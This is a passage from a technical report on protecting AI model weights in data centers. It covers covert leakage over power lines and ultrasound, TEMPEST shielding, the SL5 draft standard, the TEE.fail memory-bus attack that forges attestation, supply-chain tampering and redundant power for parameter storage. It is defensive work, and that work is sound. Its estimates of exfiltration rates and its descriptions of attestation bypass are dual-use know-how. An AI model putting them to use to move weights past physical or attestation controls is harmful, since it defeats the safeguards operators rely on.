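| Ultrasound through 50 mm of aluminum | 2 million | 93 days | 0.4 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| Ultrasound through 64 mm of steel | 17 million | 11 days | 0.05 seconds | Under a millisecond |

Errors would slow the transfer only a little. About 11 of the key's 256 bits would arrive wrong at the building's panel, but the software could send the key several times or slow down to the error-free rate of 3 bits per second, at which sending the key takes 85 seconds. *BeatCoin* (2018), a paper on stealing keys from offline cryptocurrency wallets, likewise estimates that sending a key over power lines takes seconds to minutes.

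### Compression, partial theft and faster channels

Compression does not change this conclusion. Reducing each parameter from 16 bits to 4 would cut the transfer time from 507 years to 127. Even at one bit per parameter, which would probably ruin the model, the transfer would take 32 years.

Partial theft is a more serious possibility. Many companies adapt an open model by adding a small set of extra parameters, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker who already has the open model needs only the extra parameters. At 16 bits each, 40 million of them take up 80 megabytes, which a channel of 1,000 bits per second could send in about a week. The extra parameters would be of little use to a thief if the developer kept its base model secret.

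An attacker could also use many servers at once. If 1,000 servers each sent 100 bits per second, sending the model would take about five years. The attacker would need a receiver near each server's cable, because the signals would interfere with one another at a shared panel.

The 507-year figure does not apply if someone plants hardware. MIRI expects a hidden transmitter on a power line to reach several megabits per second, as household power-line modems do. At 4 megabits per second, sending a 2-terabyte model would take 46 days. The fast ultrasound results came from transmitters pressed against clean, flat metal with gel, which would be harder to arrange in a working rack. But a transmitter built into a rack or power supply before delivery might have months to work. Inspections and supply-chain checks are more useful against such devices than limits on ordinary servers' emissions.

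### Separate and filtered power supplies

TEMPEST engineers call equipment and cables "red" if they carry unencrypted secrets and "black" if they don't. Power Systems Design, a trade magazine, explains that properly encrypted data counts as black, but that a black cable close to red equipment can pick up its signals and become red. By this definition, an accelerator running a secret model is red, while a drive holding only encrypted checkpoints is black. The SL5 draft applies the same colors to areas, which it calls Red or Black Zones depending on whether a network path to the secrets exists.

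Separate supplies give red equipment its own transformers, UPS and distribution panels, so someone with access to a black circuit, such as one for office lighting, cannot measure the red load directly. The two supplies still meet somewhere upstream, so the red side also needs a filter where its cables leave the protected area. The US Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001) implements the main US guidance on this separation, a 1995 document called TEMPEST/2-95.

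A power meter that reports a rack's consumption to the cooling software also belongs on the red side, because malicious software in the rack could send a key through the meter's readings. Averaging the readings over a longer time slows the leak but also delays the cooling response.

A line filter lets the 50- or 60-hertz supply through and blocks higher frequencies. The channel in *PowerHammer* used frequencies below 24 kilohertz. Ordinary filters do little against it because manufacturers design most of them to meet US limits on electrical noise, which start at 150 kilohertz or higher. According to MIRI, even commercial TEMPEST-grade filters typically let some frequencies in the kilohertz range through, because blocking everything above 60 hertz would waste too much power.

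The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most data that such a gap can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the width of the open frequency band in hertz, and S/N is signal power divided by noise power. A 10-kilohertz band can carry up to 10,000 bits per second if signal and noise are equally strong, but only about 144 if the noise is 100 times stronger. MIRI counts 64 power cables on a unit of eight racks. If each cable had a 10-kilohertz band with signal and noise equally strong, together they could leak up to 640,000 bits per second, enough to leak a 2-terabyte model in about 289 days. A real channel would be slower than this theoretical limit.

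MIRI therefore suggests adding random noise to each cable. Since the defender knows the noise, a monitor can subtract it and look for hidden signals. MIRI estimates that this could limit leakage to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second, leaking a model would take about 10,000 years, but a key would take five seconds, so the defender has to stop keys from affecting the power line at all.

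Power conditioning reduces leakage through power lines. A double-conversion UPS converts the incoming alternating current to direct current and back, so most fast variations in the servers' power draw do not reach the grid side. Slow variations still do, because over time the UPS has to take in as much energy as the servers use. Hiding them requires a battery large enough to cover the variation.

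### Metal enclosures and breaks in pipes

A metal enclosure weakens radio signals. According to MIRI, some enclosures designed to the US specification NSA 94-106 weaken them by 100 decibels, so only one ten-billionth of the signal's power gets out. But an AI rack needs openings for power cables, optical fiber, coolant and air. If cold plates remove 80 percent of the heat in a 50-megawatt hall, air still has to carry away the other 10 megawatts. Metal honeycombs let air through while blocking most radio waves, and bends in the ducts weaken the waves further.

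Coolant pipes can also carry electrical signals out of the protected area. Engineers can replace a short section of metal pipe with plastic at the boundary, but the water inside still conducts. MIRI roughly estimates, without independent verification, that a hidden transmitter could send hundreds of kilobits per second through even very pure water. Electrically connecting the pipe and the water to a grounded enclosure reduces this leakage.

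Sound travels through a cooling pipe and the water inside it. MIRI proposes letting the water fall through air into a tank, which interrupts both the sound and the electrical path. The tank would probably complicate a sealed cooling loop, since it exposes treated coolant to air and needs a pump to restore the pressure. Vibration through the floor is simpler to deal with, using soft mounts under the racks and air gaps between them.

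### Constant power and masking

A computer that always draws the same power leaks no information through its power line. Accelerators can do filler work during pauses, as some already do to protect the grid, but this wastes energy and still leaves some variation. Guri and colleagues also consider running random work in the background, which slows the computer down.

Keeping power draw constant is much more practical for a small key module, because doubling the consumption of a device that draws tens of watts adds only tens of watts. Its designers can also use masking, which combines the key with fresh random numbers so that no single step depends on the key alone. An attacker then has to combine measurements from several steps, which usually takes many more recordings.

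### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues require TEMPEST countermeasures in every Red Zone, built in from the start as far as possible. These include radio shielding around the zone and dedicated power conditioning, so that nobody can analyze the computers' work by monitoring the power line. Walls must also block sound, and the zone may not have windows unless safety codes require them. In a Weight Enclave, systems that process protected models must be in racks that meet NSA 94-106.

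The draft leaves three related questions open:

- which TEMPEST zone class applies to Red Zones, where such classes reflect how close an eavesdropper could get (NATO's levels assume roughly 1, 20 or 100 meters);
- whether racks need the full shielding of NSA 94-106 or a reduced version;
- how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

The third question matters most for the power and cooling equipment, because if two zones share a chiller loop or a UPS, a signal from one could reach the other through pipes or cables. The draft also does not cite TEMPEST/2-95, and the 1992 TEMPEST document it does cite sets laboratory tests for equipment. An operator following only the draft would know that a Red Zone needs dedicated power conditioning, but not how far apart to keep red and black cables.

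### The cost at tens of megawatts

TEMPEST measures have historically cost a lot for uncertain benefit. NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding from the 1960s, and after the Cold War people began to realize that usually nobody had been listening. An AI hall would need such protection for tens of megawatts of equipment. In a 50-megawatt hall, filters that waste 0.5 percent of the power would produce 250 kilowatts of heat.

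MIRI estimates that the parts for a unit of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, only about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. A 50-megawatt hall with 130-kilowatt racks has about 48 such units, so its parts would cost between $1.7 million and $7.2 million. The estimate comes from a three-week study, assumes mass production and leaves out guards and inspections. MIRI also found filter prices hard to estimate because manufacturers now make most filters to order.

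The design behind this estimate has a less strict goal than the SL5 draft does. MIRI wants to check whether countries comply with agreements on AI, and it accepts leaks of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, a 70-billion-parameter model with one byte per parameter would take more than three years to leak, but a key would take a twentieth of a second. Inexpensive enclosures and filters may therefore be enough for the accelerators that hold the parameters, but not for equipment that handles keys.

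That is a reason to give only key-handling equipment the strictest protection. A few racks of HSMs and key servers might draw 20 kilowatts, or 0.04 percent of a 50-megawatt hall. A fully shielded room with its own filtered supply, batteries and constant-power operation is affordable at that size.

Accelerators also handle keys, because each one needs a key to decrypt its part of the model. The operator can make those keys less useful to an attacker by re-encrypting the model with a new temporary key each time the accelerators load it, then deleting that encrypted copy. A leaked temporary key would not decrypt a stolen backup, because the long-term keys never leave the shielded room. The accelerators would still hold the unencrypted parameters, whose size protects them only as long as nobody has planted a fast transmitter.

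## Keeping plant and its maintenance staff outside the parameter area

Power and cooling equipment needs regular service, often by outside companies. If the equipment is in the computer room, this work gives many people enough time near the racks to attach a hidden transmitter, which may take only a few minutes. Operators can avoid most of these visits by putting the equipment elsewhere, and they can supervise the rest.

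### Why the plant brings people in

Batteries, filters, pumps and coolant all deteriorate. Technicians test UPS batteries and replace lead-acid ones after roughly three to six years. They clean the filters that keep particles out of the narrow channels in cold plates, replace worn pump seals, and check coolant samples for corrosion and bacteria. Manufacturers and specialist contractors do much of this work, partly because warranties may require it.

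In an air-cooled hall, most cooling equipment stands along the walls or outside the room. Liquid cooling requires maintenance inside the racks. Each rack has pipes called manifolds, which distribute coolant through hoses to every server. Someone repairing a leaky connector works a few centimeters from the servers and may have to pull one out.

Placing the coolant distribution units (CDUs) in a room next to the hall, rather than between the racks, keeps the technicians who service them out of the hall. For a hall with eight CDUs, each serviced four times a year, this avoids 32 technician visits to the hall a year.

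### What someone can do to a server by hand

In confidential computing, the processor creates a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypts everything the area writes to the server's main memory. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack that defeats this protection with a small device between the memory and the processor. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hobbyist could build the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

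The attack exploits predictable encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address always looks the same when encrypted with the same key. An observer cannot decrypt the data directly but can recognize repetitions, which can reveal a secret the processor is using.

The most worrying result for an AI developer concerns attestation, by which a server proves to a key service that it is running approved software. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign false reports for any computer. They could also pass off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and so run unprotected GPU work that appeared protected. A key service that relied only on such reports could release a model's key to an unprotected machine. The team broke the security of several blockchain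 systems and a language-model interface, but did not report taking a commercial model's parameters.

The attacker must also take over the core of the operating system, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The device needs a separate memory module, whereas accelerator memory is inside the chip's package, and in NVIDIA's GB200 racks even the main processor's memory is soldered to the board. But the article describes the attack as taking three minutes, so it could be over before guards with a five-minute response time arrive.

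Two similar attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, TEE.fail works on DDR5, so it also affects the newest protections from Intel and AMD.

Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the product's protections do not cover physical attacks and that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report Intel as saying that no software update can change the memory encryption in current processors.

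The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud provider that guards its buildings well. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, argues that the attacks confirm the need to trust whoever physically hosts the running machine. The guide does not extend this trust to technicians who can only touch machines that are switched off. But a technician servicing a switched-off server could install a device that operates after the restart.

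One remedy is to check where a server is as well as what it runs. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that cloud providers issue certificates that tie a protected machine to a trusted data center. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which the key service accepts only specific processors that the owner knows are in secure places. A developer with its own data center can easily keep a list of these processors.

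These checks stop an attacker from using a forged report on a computer elsewhere, but they do not detect a device inside an approved server. People normally switch a server off before removing its memory, so an unexplained shutdown is a warning sign. If a server has been opened or has stopped unexpectedly, the key service can withhold keys from it until a second person has inspected it.

### Which equipment can move out

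A sensible layout has three nested areas. The outer area contains the plant, either in separate buildings or in galleries (service corridors beside the computer hall). The middle area is the hall itself, which contains the accelerators. The inner area is a smaller locked room within the hall that holds the parameter store and key-handling equipment, so that someone replacing an accelerator does not also get close to the backups and key modules.

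| Equipment | Can it leave the hall? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, generators, chillers, cooling towers | Yes | Only cables and pipes connect it to the hall |
| UPS and batteries | Yes | A separate building also reduces the fire risk |
| CDUs that serve several racks | Usually | Longer pipes can connect them |
| CDUs built into a rack | No | They share the servers' cabinet |
| Manifolds, hoses and cold plates | No | They connect directly to servers and chips |
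| Rack power shelves | Not at 48 volts | The current is too large to carry far |

The power shelves have to stay because current rises as voltage falls. A 130-kilowatt rack draws about 180 amperes from a 415-volt three-phase supply, but about 2,700 amperes at 48 volts. The heat lost in a cable increases with the square of the current, so a conductor of the same size would lose more than 200 times as much at 48 volts. NVIDIA has announced racks that run on 800-volt direct current. This would reduce the current to about 163 amperes and allow much of the conversion equipment to move to a gallery, though each server would still need a final converter.

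Moving the CDUs away from the racks also gives the chips more time if cooling fails while the CDU's pumps are still running. Suppose one CDU serves five 130-kilowatt racks, and moving it to a gallery adds 20 meters of pipe in each direction. If the pipe is 10 centimeters wide, the extra length holds about 314 kg of water, or 63 kg per rack. A rack that previously had 100 kg of water would then take 79 seconds instead of 48 to warm by 15 °C. But the longer pipes have more joints that can leak, and the pumps need more power.

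A gallery has to be secure too, because a technician there can't open a server but can stop a training run by closing a valve or switching off a pump. An operator concerned only about theft might protect the gallery with an ordinary lock and a camera, but one also concerned about sabotage has to control who enters and what they do. Separate galleries for the main and spare CDUs would prevent one visitor from reaching both.

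### The SL5 draft standard

The draft SL5 standard has unusually detailed rules for an area that holds model parameters. Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati and four co-authors wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI laboratories, data center operators and chip providers among the group's participants. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but note that those staff do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

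The draft, version 0.1, was published in March 2026 and has no legal force. It is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's general catalog of security controls, SP 800-53. Its requirements assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Nobody can rebuild a data hall that quickly, so the draft covers only preparations that take a long time.

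The protected network inside the Red Zones, which the draft calls the SL5 Network, may span several buildings but has no connection to the outside world. Red and Black Zones can share a building, so a plant gallery next to the computer hall could be a Black Zone as long as its pump and power controllers have no network link to the servers.

A Weight Enclave contains the systems for training and running the model and for studying its internal workings. Only tested and signed code may run there, and programmers cannot work interactively. Experiments that do not need the parameters run elsewhere in the network. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether an enclave needs its own racks, its own room or its own building. The choice matters greatly for maintenance, because an enclave that is only a row of racks would share its room with equipment that other technicians have to service.

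Hardware enforces the limit on data leaving an enclave, but the draft does not set a figure. A limit of about 63 kilobytes per second would make stealing a 2-terabyte model over the network take at least a year. At four bytes of text per word fragment, all users together could receive about 16,000 fragments per second. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. The approach assumes that a model is much larger than the output its users need, and Thiergart and colleagues say that other controls are necessary if it is not.

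The network limit does not stop someone from carrying data out by hand. A 2-terabyte flash drive can be the size of a stick of chewing gum. A stricter network limit makes this route more attractive, so the rules for visitors matter more.

### Two cleared people for every visit

Every entrance to a Red Zone must have interlocking doors with more than one identity check and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. At least two authorized people must be inside at all times. The draft divides employees into five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest, SenL-5, may enter without an escort. A SenL-5 employee must continuously escort everyone else, including staff at the second-highest level and all vendors, and their activity must be logged. A repair by one outside technician therefore occupies at least two cleared employees.

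An escort has to understand the job, because a guard unfamiliar with server hardware may watch a technician install an extra board and not realize anything is wrong. For cooling work, an escort should know which parts the job requires, count them on the way in and out, and keep the technician away from servers the job does not involve. The ban on wireless devices in Red Zones also covers cameras and microphones, so a technician cannot bring a phone or an ordinary tablet with the repair manual. The operator needs to provide wired diagnostic tools that never leave the zone.

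Two-person rules fail if both people cooperate with an attacker. NIST suggests rotating the people who jointly approve sensitive commands, and operators can rotate escorts too. SenL-5 employees must complete a detailed disclosure form and an interview, and undergo new checks every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and leave open whether SL5 requires government help with vetting.

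### Openings for pipes, cables and air

Power cables, cooling pipes and sprinkler lines have to pass through the walls, floor or ceiling of a Red Zone without leaving gaps. The draft refers to ICD 705 and gives no dimensions or construction details.

The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* treats large ducts as possible entrances for intruders. Openings larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimeters) need protection such as steel bars, a metal grille or an intrusion sensor. Ducts less than six inches across in one direction do not need bars because a person cannot fit through. Where a duct has bars, an access port lets inspectors check that nobody has cut them. Even small ducts may need treatment to keep people outside from hearing conversations, and builders have to seal the gaps around pipes and cables.

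These rules suit offices better than AI halls, which need far more cooling. In a 50-megawatt hall where air removes 10 megawatts of the heat, about 550 cubic meters of air must flow through every second if it warms by 15 °C. At 5 meters per second, that requires ducts with a total cross-section of 110 square meters in each direction. Water that warms by 10 °C and flows at 2.5 meters per second could remove all 50 megawatts through pipes with a total cross-section of less than half a square meter in each direction.

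Designers can therefore keep the air inside the hall and cool it there with water from outside. The remaining openings are much smaller and easier to protect. However, the fans and air coolers have to be in the hall, where they need cleaning and new filters. One compromise is to build them into the wall, with a locked grille on the hall side, so that technicians can reach the motors and filters from the gallery. The grille also has to meet the shielding requirements.

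The draft leaves open the harder problem of plant that serves several Red Zones. Giving each zone its own CDUs keeps the coolant loops separate, but closing one valve in the building's water supply can still cut off cooling to all the zones. Someone who services the shared equipment can therefore affect several zones without entering any of them.

Thiergart and colleagues allow a company's own chief security officer or site security manager to certify the building, though they ask in the draft whether self-certification offers meaningful assurance. An outside inspector seems worthwhile for wall openings, because the people who approved an expensive hall have a reason to overlook a badly placed duct.

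### How commercial practice compares

Ordinary data centers also have layers of protection. *EN 50600-2-5:2021*, the physical security part of the European data center standard, assigns spaces to four protection classes:

1. public or semi-public areas;
2. areas open to all authorized employees and visitors;
3. areas restricted to specified employees and visitors;
4. areas restricted to specified employees who need to be there.

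People without the right authorization need an escort in classes 3 and 4. An operator could put the plant gallery in class 3 and the computer hall in class 4. The international standard ISO/IEC 22237-6 (ISO/IEC, 2024) covers similar topics, with requirements for access, intrusion and fires that start inside the building.

Class 4 has similar limits to a Red Zone on who may enter, but looser rules for working inside. An authorized employee can be there alone, whereas the SL5 draft requires two people. The European standard also leaves electromagnetic compatibility to other standards, while the draft includes measures against leaking signals.

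TIA-942 is an American standard intended mainly to keep data centers running. It rates facilities from 1 to 4. At level 3, staff can take any part of the power or cooling system out of service without stopping the computers. This prevents many outages, but it means technicians do maintenance while the accelerators hold unencrypted parameters. If the plant is in the same hall as the servers, a higher rating can mean that technicians enter the hall more often while the servers are running.

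Buildings may fall short of their specifications. The Security Industry Association (2025) reports that designers often reuse specifications from other industries or older data centers. As a result, some cameras meant to recognize faces are mounted 18 feet (5.5 meters) up, and some data centers open before their perimeter security works. The association's later principles (Security Industry Association, 2026) require security staff to help choose the site before the company buys land or signs a lease.

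The Foundation for American Innovation examined a different set of standards in its gap analysis of February 2026, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists. It considered data centers with one owner and one user that train frontier models. Its main finding was that the most widely used standards work well for the environments they were written for, but that their authors did not have AI training in mind. Three of the gaps bear on maintenance:

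- Security checks usually sit at the network's boundary, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between accelerators inside it, where a device that a technician connects may pass no checkpoint.
- The management network that controls the servers can spread one compromise across the whole cluster. The foundation recommends giving it the highest level of protection, so a plant contractor should never plug a laptop into it.
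- Data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals, except for classified facilities.

The foundation recommends adapting an existing standard such as SP 800-53, with explicit additions for AI, rather than waiting for a new one. Thiergart and colleagues took the same approach in the SL5 draft, published the following month.

### Equipment that arrives already tampered with

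Keeping technicians out of the hall does not help if the equipment contains a hidden device. The danger depends on where the equipment is installed and what it connects to.

| Equipment | Usual place | What tampering could do |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Outdoors | Cut the power, or damage equipment that is slow to replace |
| CDU | Gallery or hall | Stop the coolant, or attack other controllers on its network |
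| Rack or server power supply | Beside or inside the servers | Cut the power, measure the load closely, or send stolen data over the power line |

Among power and cooling equipment, a tampered power supply is the greatest threat to secrecy because it is next to the servers, always has electricity and often exchanges data with the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). A transformer usually has no data connection to the servers, though its monitoring electronics may have their own network link.

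IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, considers components made in China especially risky but warns that those made elsewhere may be vulnerable too. It recommends that governments find out which data center parts come from China and move their production to more trusted places.

There is little public evidence of tampering. In 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials had taken a large Chinese-made transformer to Sandia National Laboratories for examination. The officials have published no finding of tampering. In 2025, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. An inverter resembles the electronics of a UPS in some ways, but the report did not establish that anyone had used the devices for an attack. Neither case involved a data center.

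The SL5 draft requires operators to inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These work better on a power supply than on a transformer weighing many tonnes. Opening every power supply would be expensive, so an operator may inspect a random sample. If inspectors examine a fraction f of the units and k of them contain a device, the chance of finding at least one is about:

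1 − (1 − f)^k

Inspecting 10 percent of the units would find at least one of 20 tampered units with a probability of about 88 percent, even among thousands of units. If only one unit had been tampered with, the inspection would find it only 10 percent of the time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defense against an attacker who needs many devices to copy a whole model, but a poor one for the room that holds the keys, where one device may be enough. That room needs only a few power supplies, so the operator can inspect them all and choose at random where to install each one.

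Buying from several suppliers also makes it harder for an attacker to predict which unit will be beside which server. Operators should disable a manufacturer's remote access before installation unless they have a specific use for it. Spare parts need the same checks and sealed storage as the originals, because a technician rushing to replace a failed unit has little time to inspect the new one.

### What it costs in repair time and staff

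The largest cost is probably staffing. Keeping two cleared employees available at all hours takes 336 person-hours a week. If each employee works 35 hours a week after leave and training, the operator needs about ten people to staff a single pair. Simultaneous repairs in separate rooms require a second pair. Moving the plant into a gallery saves money because pump and battery technicians no longer need SenL-5 escorts for routine work.

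Waiting for an escort has little effect on the computers when the equipment has spare units. For example, a cooling system may have seven CDUs and need only six. If each CDU fails once every 20,000 hours and takes four hours to repair, it is out of service 0.02 percent of the time. There are 21 possible pairs, so two are out at once for about 26 seconds a year. If waiting for an escort doubles the repair time to eight hours, this rises to about 106 seconds. Both figures assume that the failures are independent.

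Parts inside a rack usually have less backup. If a broken manifold stops a rack of 72 accelerators, a two-hour wait for escorts loses 144 accelerator-hours. If the training job cannot continue without that rack, the other racks sit idle too, and a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 200,000 accelerator-hours. A few spare racks, already connected and approved, would let the job resume while the repair waits for an escort.

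Finding enough suitable people may be harder than paying for them. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that strictly separating information would reduce productivity too much. She added that many technical staff are not US citizens and that few engineers want to move to remote data centers. Maintenance contractors have a similar problem, since a manufacturer may have only a few technicians in a region who know a particular CDU. An operator can ask for the same named technicians at every visit and begin vetting them before the equipment arrives.

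All of this is easier in a new building. IAPS notes that adding security later is harder and more expensive than including it from the start. In a hall where the CDUs already stand among the racks, moving them would require new pipes and a long shutdown. The operator can instead schedule CDU maintenance for times when the nearby accelerators are not running a protected model, then inspect the servers before the key service lets them load a protected model again.

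## Giving parameter storage its own power and cooling

Accelerators use nearly all the electricity at a large training site, while the machines that store the parameters and keys use very little. Backup power for accelerators is expensive, and Microsoft says that going without it near Atlanta saves money and time. Backup for the parameter store alone costs far less. Flash drives keep their data without electricity, so a separate supply is mainly useful for letting the store finish writing, keeping the key service, locks and alarms running, and stopping faults in the main plant from reaching the store.

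### Sizing the store

Suppose a 100-megawatt site trains a trillion-parameter model and keeps 100 checkpoints of 14 TB each, or 1.4 petabytes. If the run saves a checkpoint every 19 minutes, the latest 100 cover only the last 32 hours. The operator might therefore keep the latest 50 and 50 older ones spread over the previous weeks, in case an error has gone unnoticed.

As a rough estimate, the store might draw about 10 kilowatts, or 0.01 percent of the site's power. Sixty flash drives of 30 TB each provide 1.8 petabytes, which leaves room for the extra data that protects against failed drives. At 25 watts each, the drives need 1.5 kilowatts. Servers, network switches, key modules and the room's locks, cameras and alarms account for the rest. Even if the store drew 20 kilowatts, it would use only 0.02 percent of the site's power.

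Running the store on batteries for a day takes 240 kilowatt-hours, about as much as four electric car batteries hold. The same batteries would run the whole site for less than nine seconds. The store's cooling also has to run on batteries, because a storage rack without cooling can overheat in minutes. If the cooling draws another 3 kilowatts, running both for a day takes 312 kilowatt-hours.

Most data center batteries last far less than a day. SF Compute's *Colo Requirements* (2026), the company's conditions for data centers that want to host its AI servers, gives 9 to 10 minutes as a typical UPS runtime. The store's batteries should protect it even if the generators never start, and a day of power leaves time to bring in a small generator on a trailer. A day also matches the backup time the ICD 705 specification requires for intrusion alarms. In a longer outage, staff could shut down the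 drives and keep only the keys, locks and alarms running. If these draw 1.3 kilowatts including cooling, full batteries would last ten days.

According to Gerber (2026), data centers put batteries outdoors, in UPS rooms, and in or beside the racks. Outdoor batteries often exchange power with the grid, and rack batteries, which were previously used only for backup, are starting to do the same. The parameter store's batteries should be outdoors or in their own room because of the fire risk, and they should be used only to back up the store. A battery that also sells power to the grid or smooths the power swings of a training run may be half empty when an outage begins.

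Two small air conditioners, each able to remove all 10 kilowatts of heat, are enough to cool the store even if one breaks down. Each needs its own outdoor unit and must not depend on the building's chilled water, so that a failure of the main pumps or chillers does not affect the store.

### What the supply protects

When the main power fails, a parameter store with its own supply can empty its drives' caches and mark an interrupted checkpoint as incomplete. Staff can send encrypted copies to another site if the network equipment on that route also runs on the store's supply. The key service is ready when the accelerators restart, and the doors, cameras and alarms around it keep power throughout.

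Keeping the storage system running also avoids the risk that it will not restart. Michigan State University's research computing center took its cluster down in May 2025 for maintenance and tests of the building's power and generators. According to MSU ICER (2025), one large storage system developed problems during the tests, and a failed component then blocked access to its files. The cluster returned to service without that system. Almost three days later, staff and the manufacturer were still checking the system's integrity. The center reported no lost data, but a training run with its checkpoints on that system would have had to wait.

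The separate supply does not protect the parameters in the accelerators. A 100-megawatt site might have 50,000 accelerators, and if they save every 19 minutes, a power failure destroys about 7,900 accelerator-hours of work on average. The store's batteries also cannot enable a final save, because the accelerators need power to send their data.

If the racks save to their own flash drives first, as in AMD's layout, the newest checkpoint may also be outside the store. Those drives keep a finished checkpoint through an outage, but nobody can read it until the main power returns, and a fire in the hall could destroy it.

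### N, N+1 and 2N

The store's supply consists of a battery system and the breakers and cables that connect it to the racks. Suppose each of these two parts has a 0.5 percent chance of failing during a grid outage, and all failures are independent.

| Arrangement | Equipment | Chance that the store loses power |
|---|---|---|
| N | One battery system, one set of breakers and cables | 1 in 100 |
| N+1 | Two battery systems, one set of breakers and cables | 1 in 200 |
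| 2N | Two battery systems, each with its own breakers and cables | 1 in 10,000 |

A spare battery system removes only part of the risk, because a fault in the shared breakers or cables still cuts off both batteries. With 2N power, which has two independent supplies, and dual-corded servers connected to both, the store loses power only if both supplies fail.

In a large hall, 2N costs much more than N+1. If the load needs ten UPS units, N+1 takes eleven and 2N takes twenty. AMD warns that both become harder and more expensive at the power levels of AI racks. But the store needs only one unit, so N+1 and 2N both take two, and 2N adds little more than a second set of breakers and cables. The batteries don't have to double in size either. Two batteries of 156 kilowatt-hours together run the store for a day, or for 12 hours if one fails.

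Uptime Institute's four tiers are the best-known way to classify redundancy. Its *Tier Certification* defines them by what happens during maintenance and after a failure. The equipment column below follows a summary by Siemens.

| Tier | Minimum equipment | Planned maintenance | Unexpected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | N | Whole site shuts down | Affects the site |
| II | N+1 | Whole site shuts down | A failed unit may affect the site; failed distribution will |
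| III | N+1, with two distribution paths | No shutdown | Can still affect the site |
| IV | N after any failure, with two active paths | No shutdown | A single failure does not affect the site |

Traver (2020) stresses that at Tier III the N+1 requirement applies to every component and path, so a spare UPS alone is not enough. Tier IV requires enough equipment to carry the load after any single failure, whether through 2N or another arrangement. It also requires continuous cooling and compartmentalization, the physical separation of redundant systems. Two complete supplies in the same room are 2N but do not meet Tier IV, because one fire could destroy both.

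The tiers apply to whole data centers, but a designer can treat the parameter store as a small data center of its own. Uptime Institute (2021) says that a higher tier is not always better, because owners can overspend on less important work. Even Tier I includes a UPS and a generator, so a hall whose accelerators have neither falls below Tier I, but the parameter store beside it could still follow the principles of Tier IV.

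No tier has a guaranteed number of hours of downtime. Uptime Institute dropped such figures in 2009 because a site's availability depends heavily on how staff run it, whatever the design.

### Why two supplies can fail together

If two supplies each fail in 1 percent of outages and their failures are independent, both fail in 1 in 10,000 outages. In practice, some causes disable both at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of such failures, beginning with a reactor safety study in 1975.

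The simplest way to account for them is the beta-factor method. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, it divides a component's failures into a fraction β (beta) with a shared cause and a remainder that happens at random. If each supply fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. With p at 1 percent and β at 10 percent, the first term is 0.1 percent and the second about 0.008 percent. Both supplies fail in about 1 outage out of 925, nearly eleven times the rate from the simple multiplication.

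| Design | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that every supply fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two supplies | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two supplies | 10% | 1 in 925 |
| Three supplies | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two supplies | 1% | 1 in 5,050 |

A third supply hardly helps, because a shared cause disables it too. Reducing shared causes from 10 percent of failures to 1 percent makes total failure less than a fifth as likely.

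The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, and β is hard to measure for a particular site because total failures are rare. The failures at CyrusOne and Brookhaven show that a shared cause can make cooling fail despite a large amount of spare equipment, but not how common this is, since nobody publishes a report when the spare equipment works.

### Removing the shared causes

Designers can remove many shared causes cheaply at this size, if they do so before construction.

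| Shared by both supplies | What could go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Room | A fire or leak reaches both | Two fire-rated rooms |
| Cable route | An excavator or a fire cuts both | Cables that enter from opposite sides |
| Controller | A fault or an intruder stops both | Supplies that start and run on their own |
| Firmware version | Both have the same flaw | Two manufacturers, or updates a month apart |
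| Fuel tank | Both generators get dirty fuel or none | Separate tanks, and batteries that last a day |
| Water main | A burst pipe stops all cooling | Air conditioners that use no water |
| Maintenance crew | The same mistake is made twice | Work on the second supply only after testing the first |
| Emergency power-off | One button cuts everything | Separate buttons and circuits |

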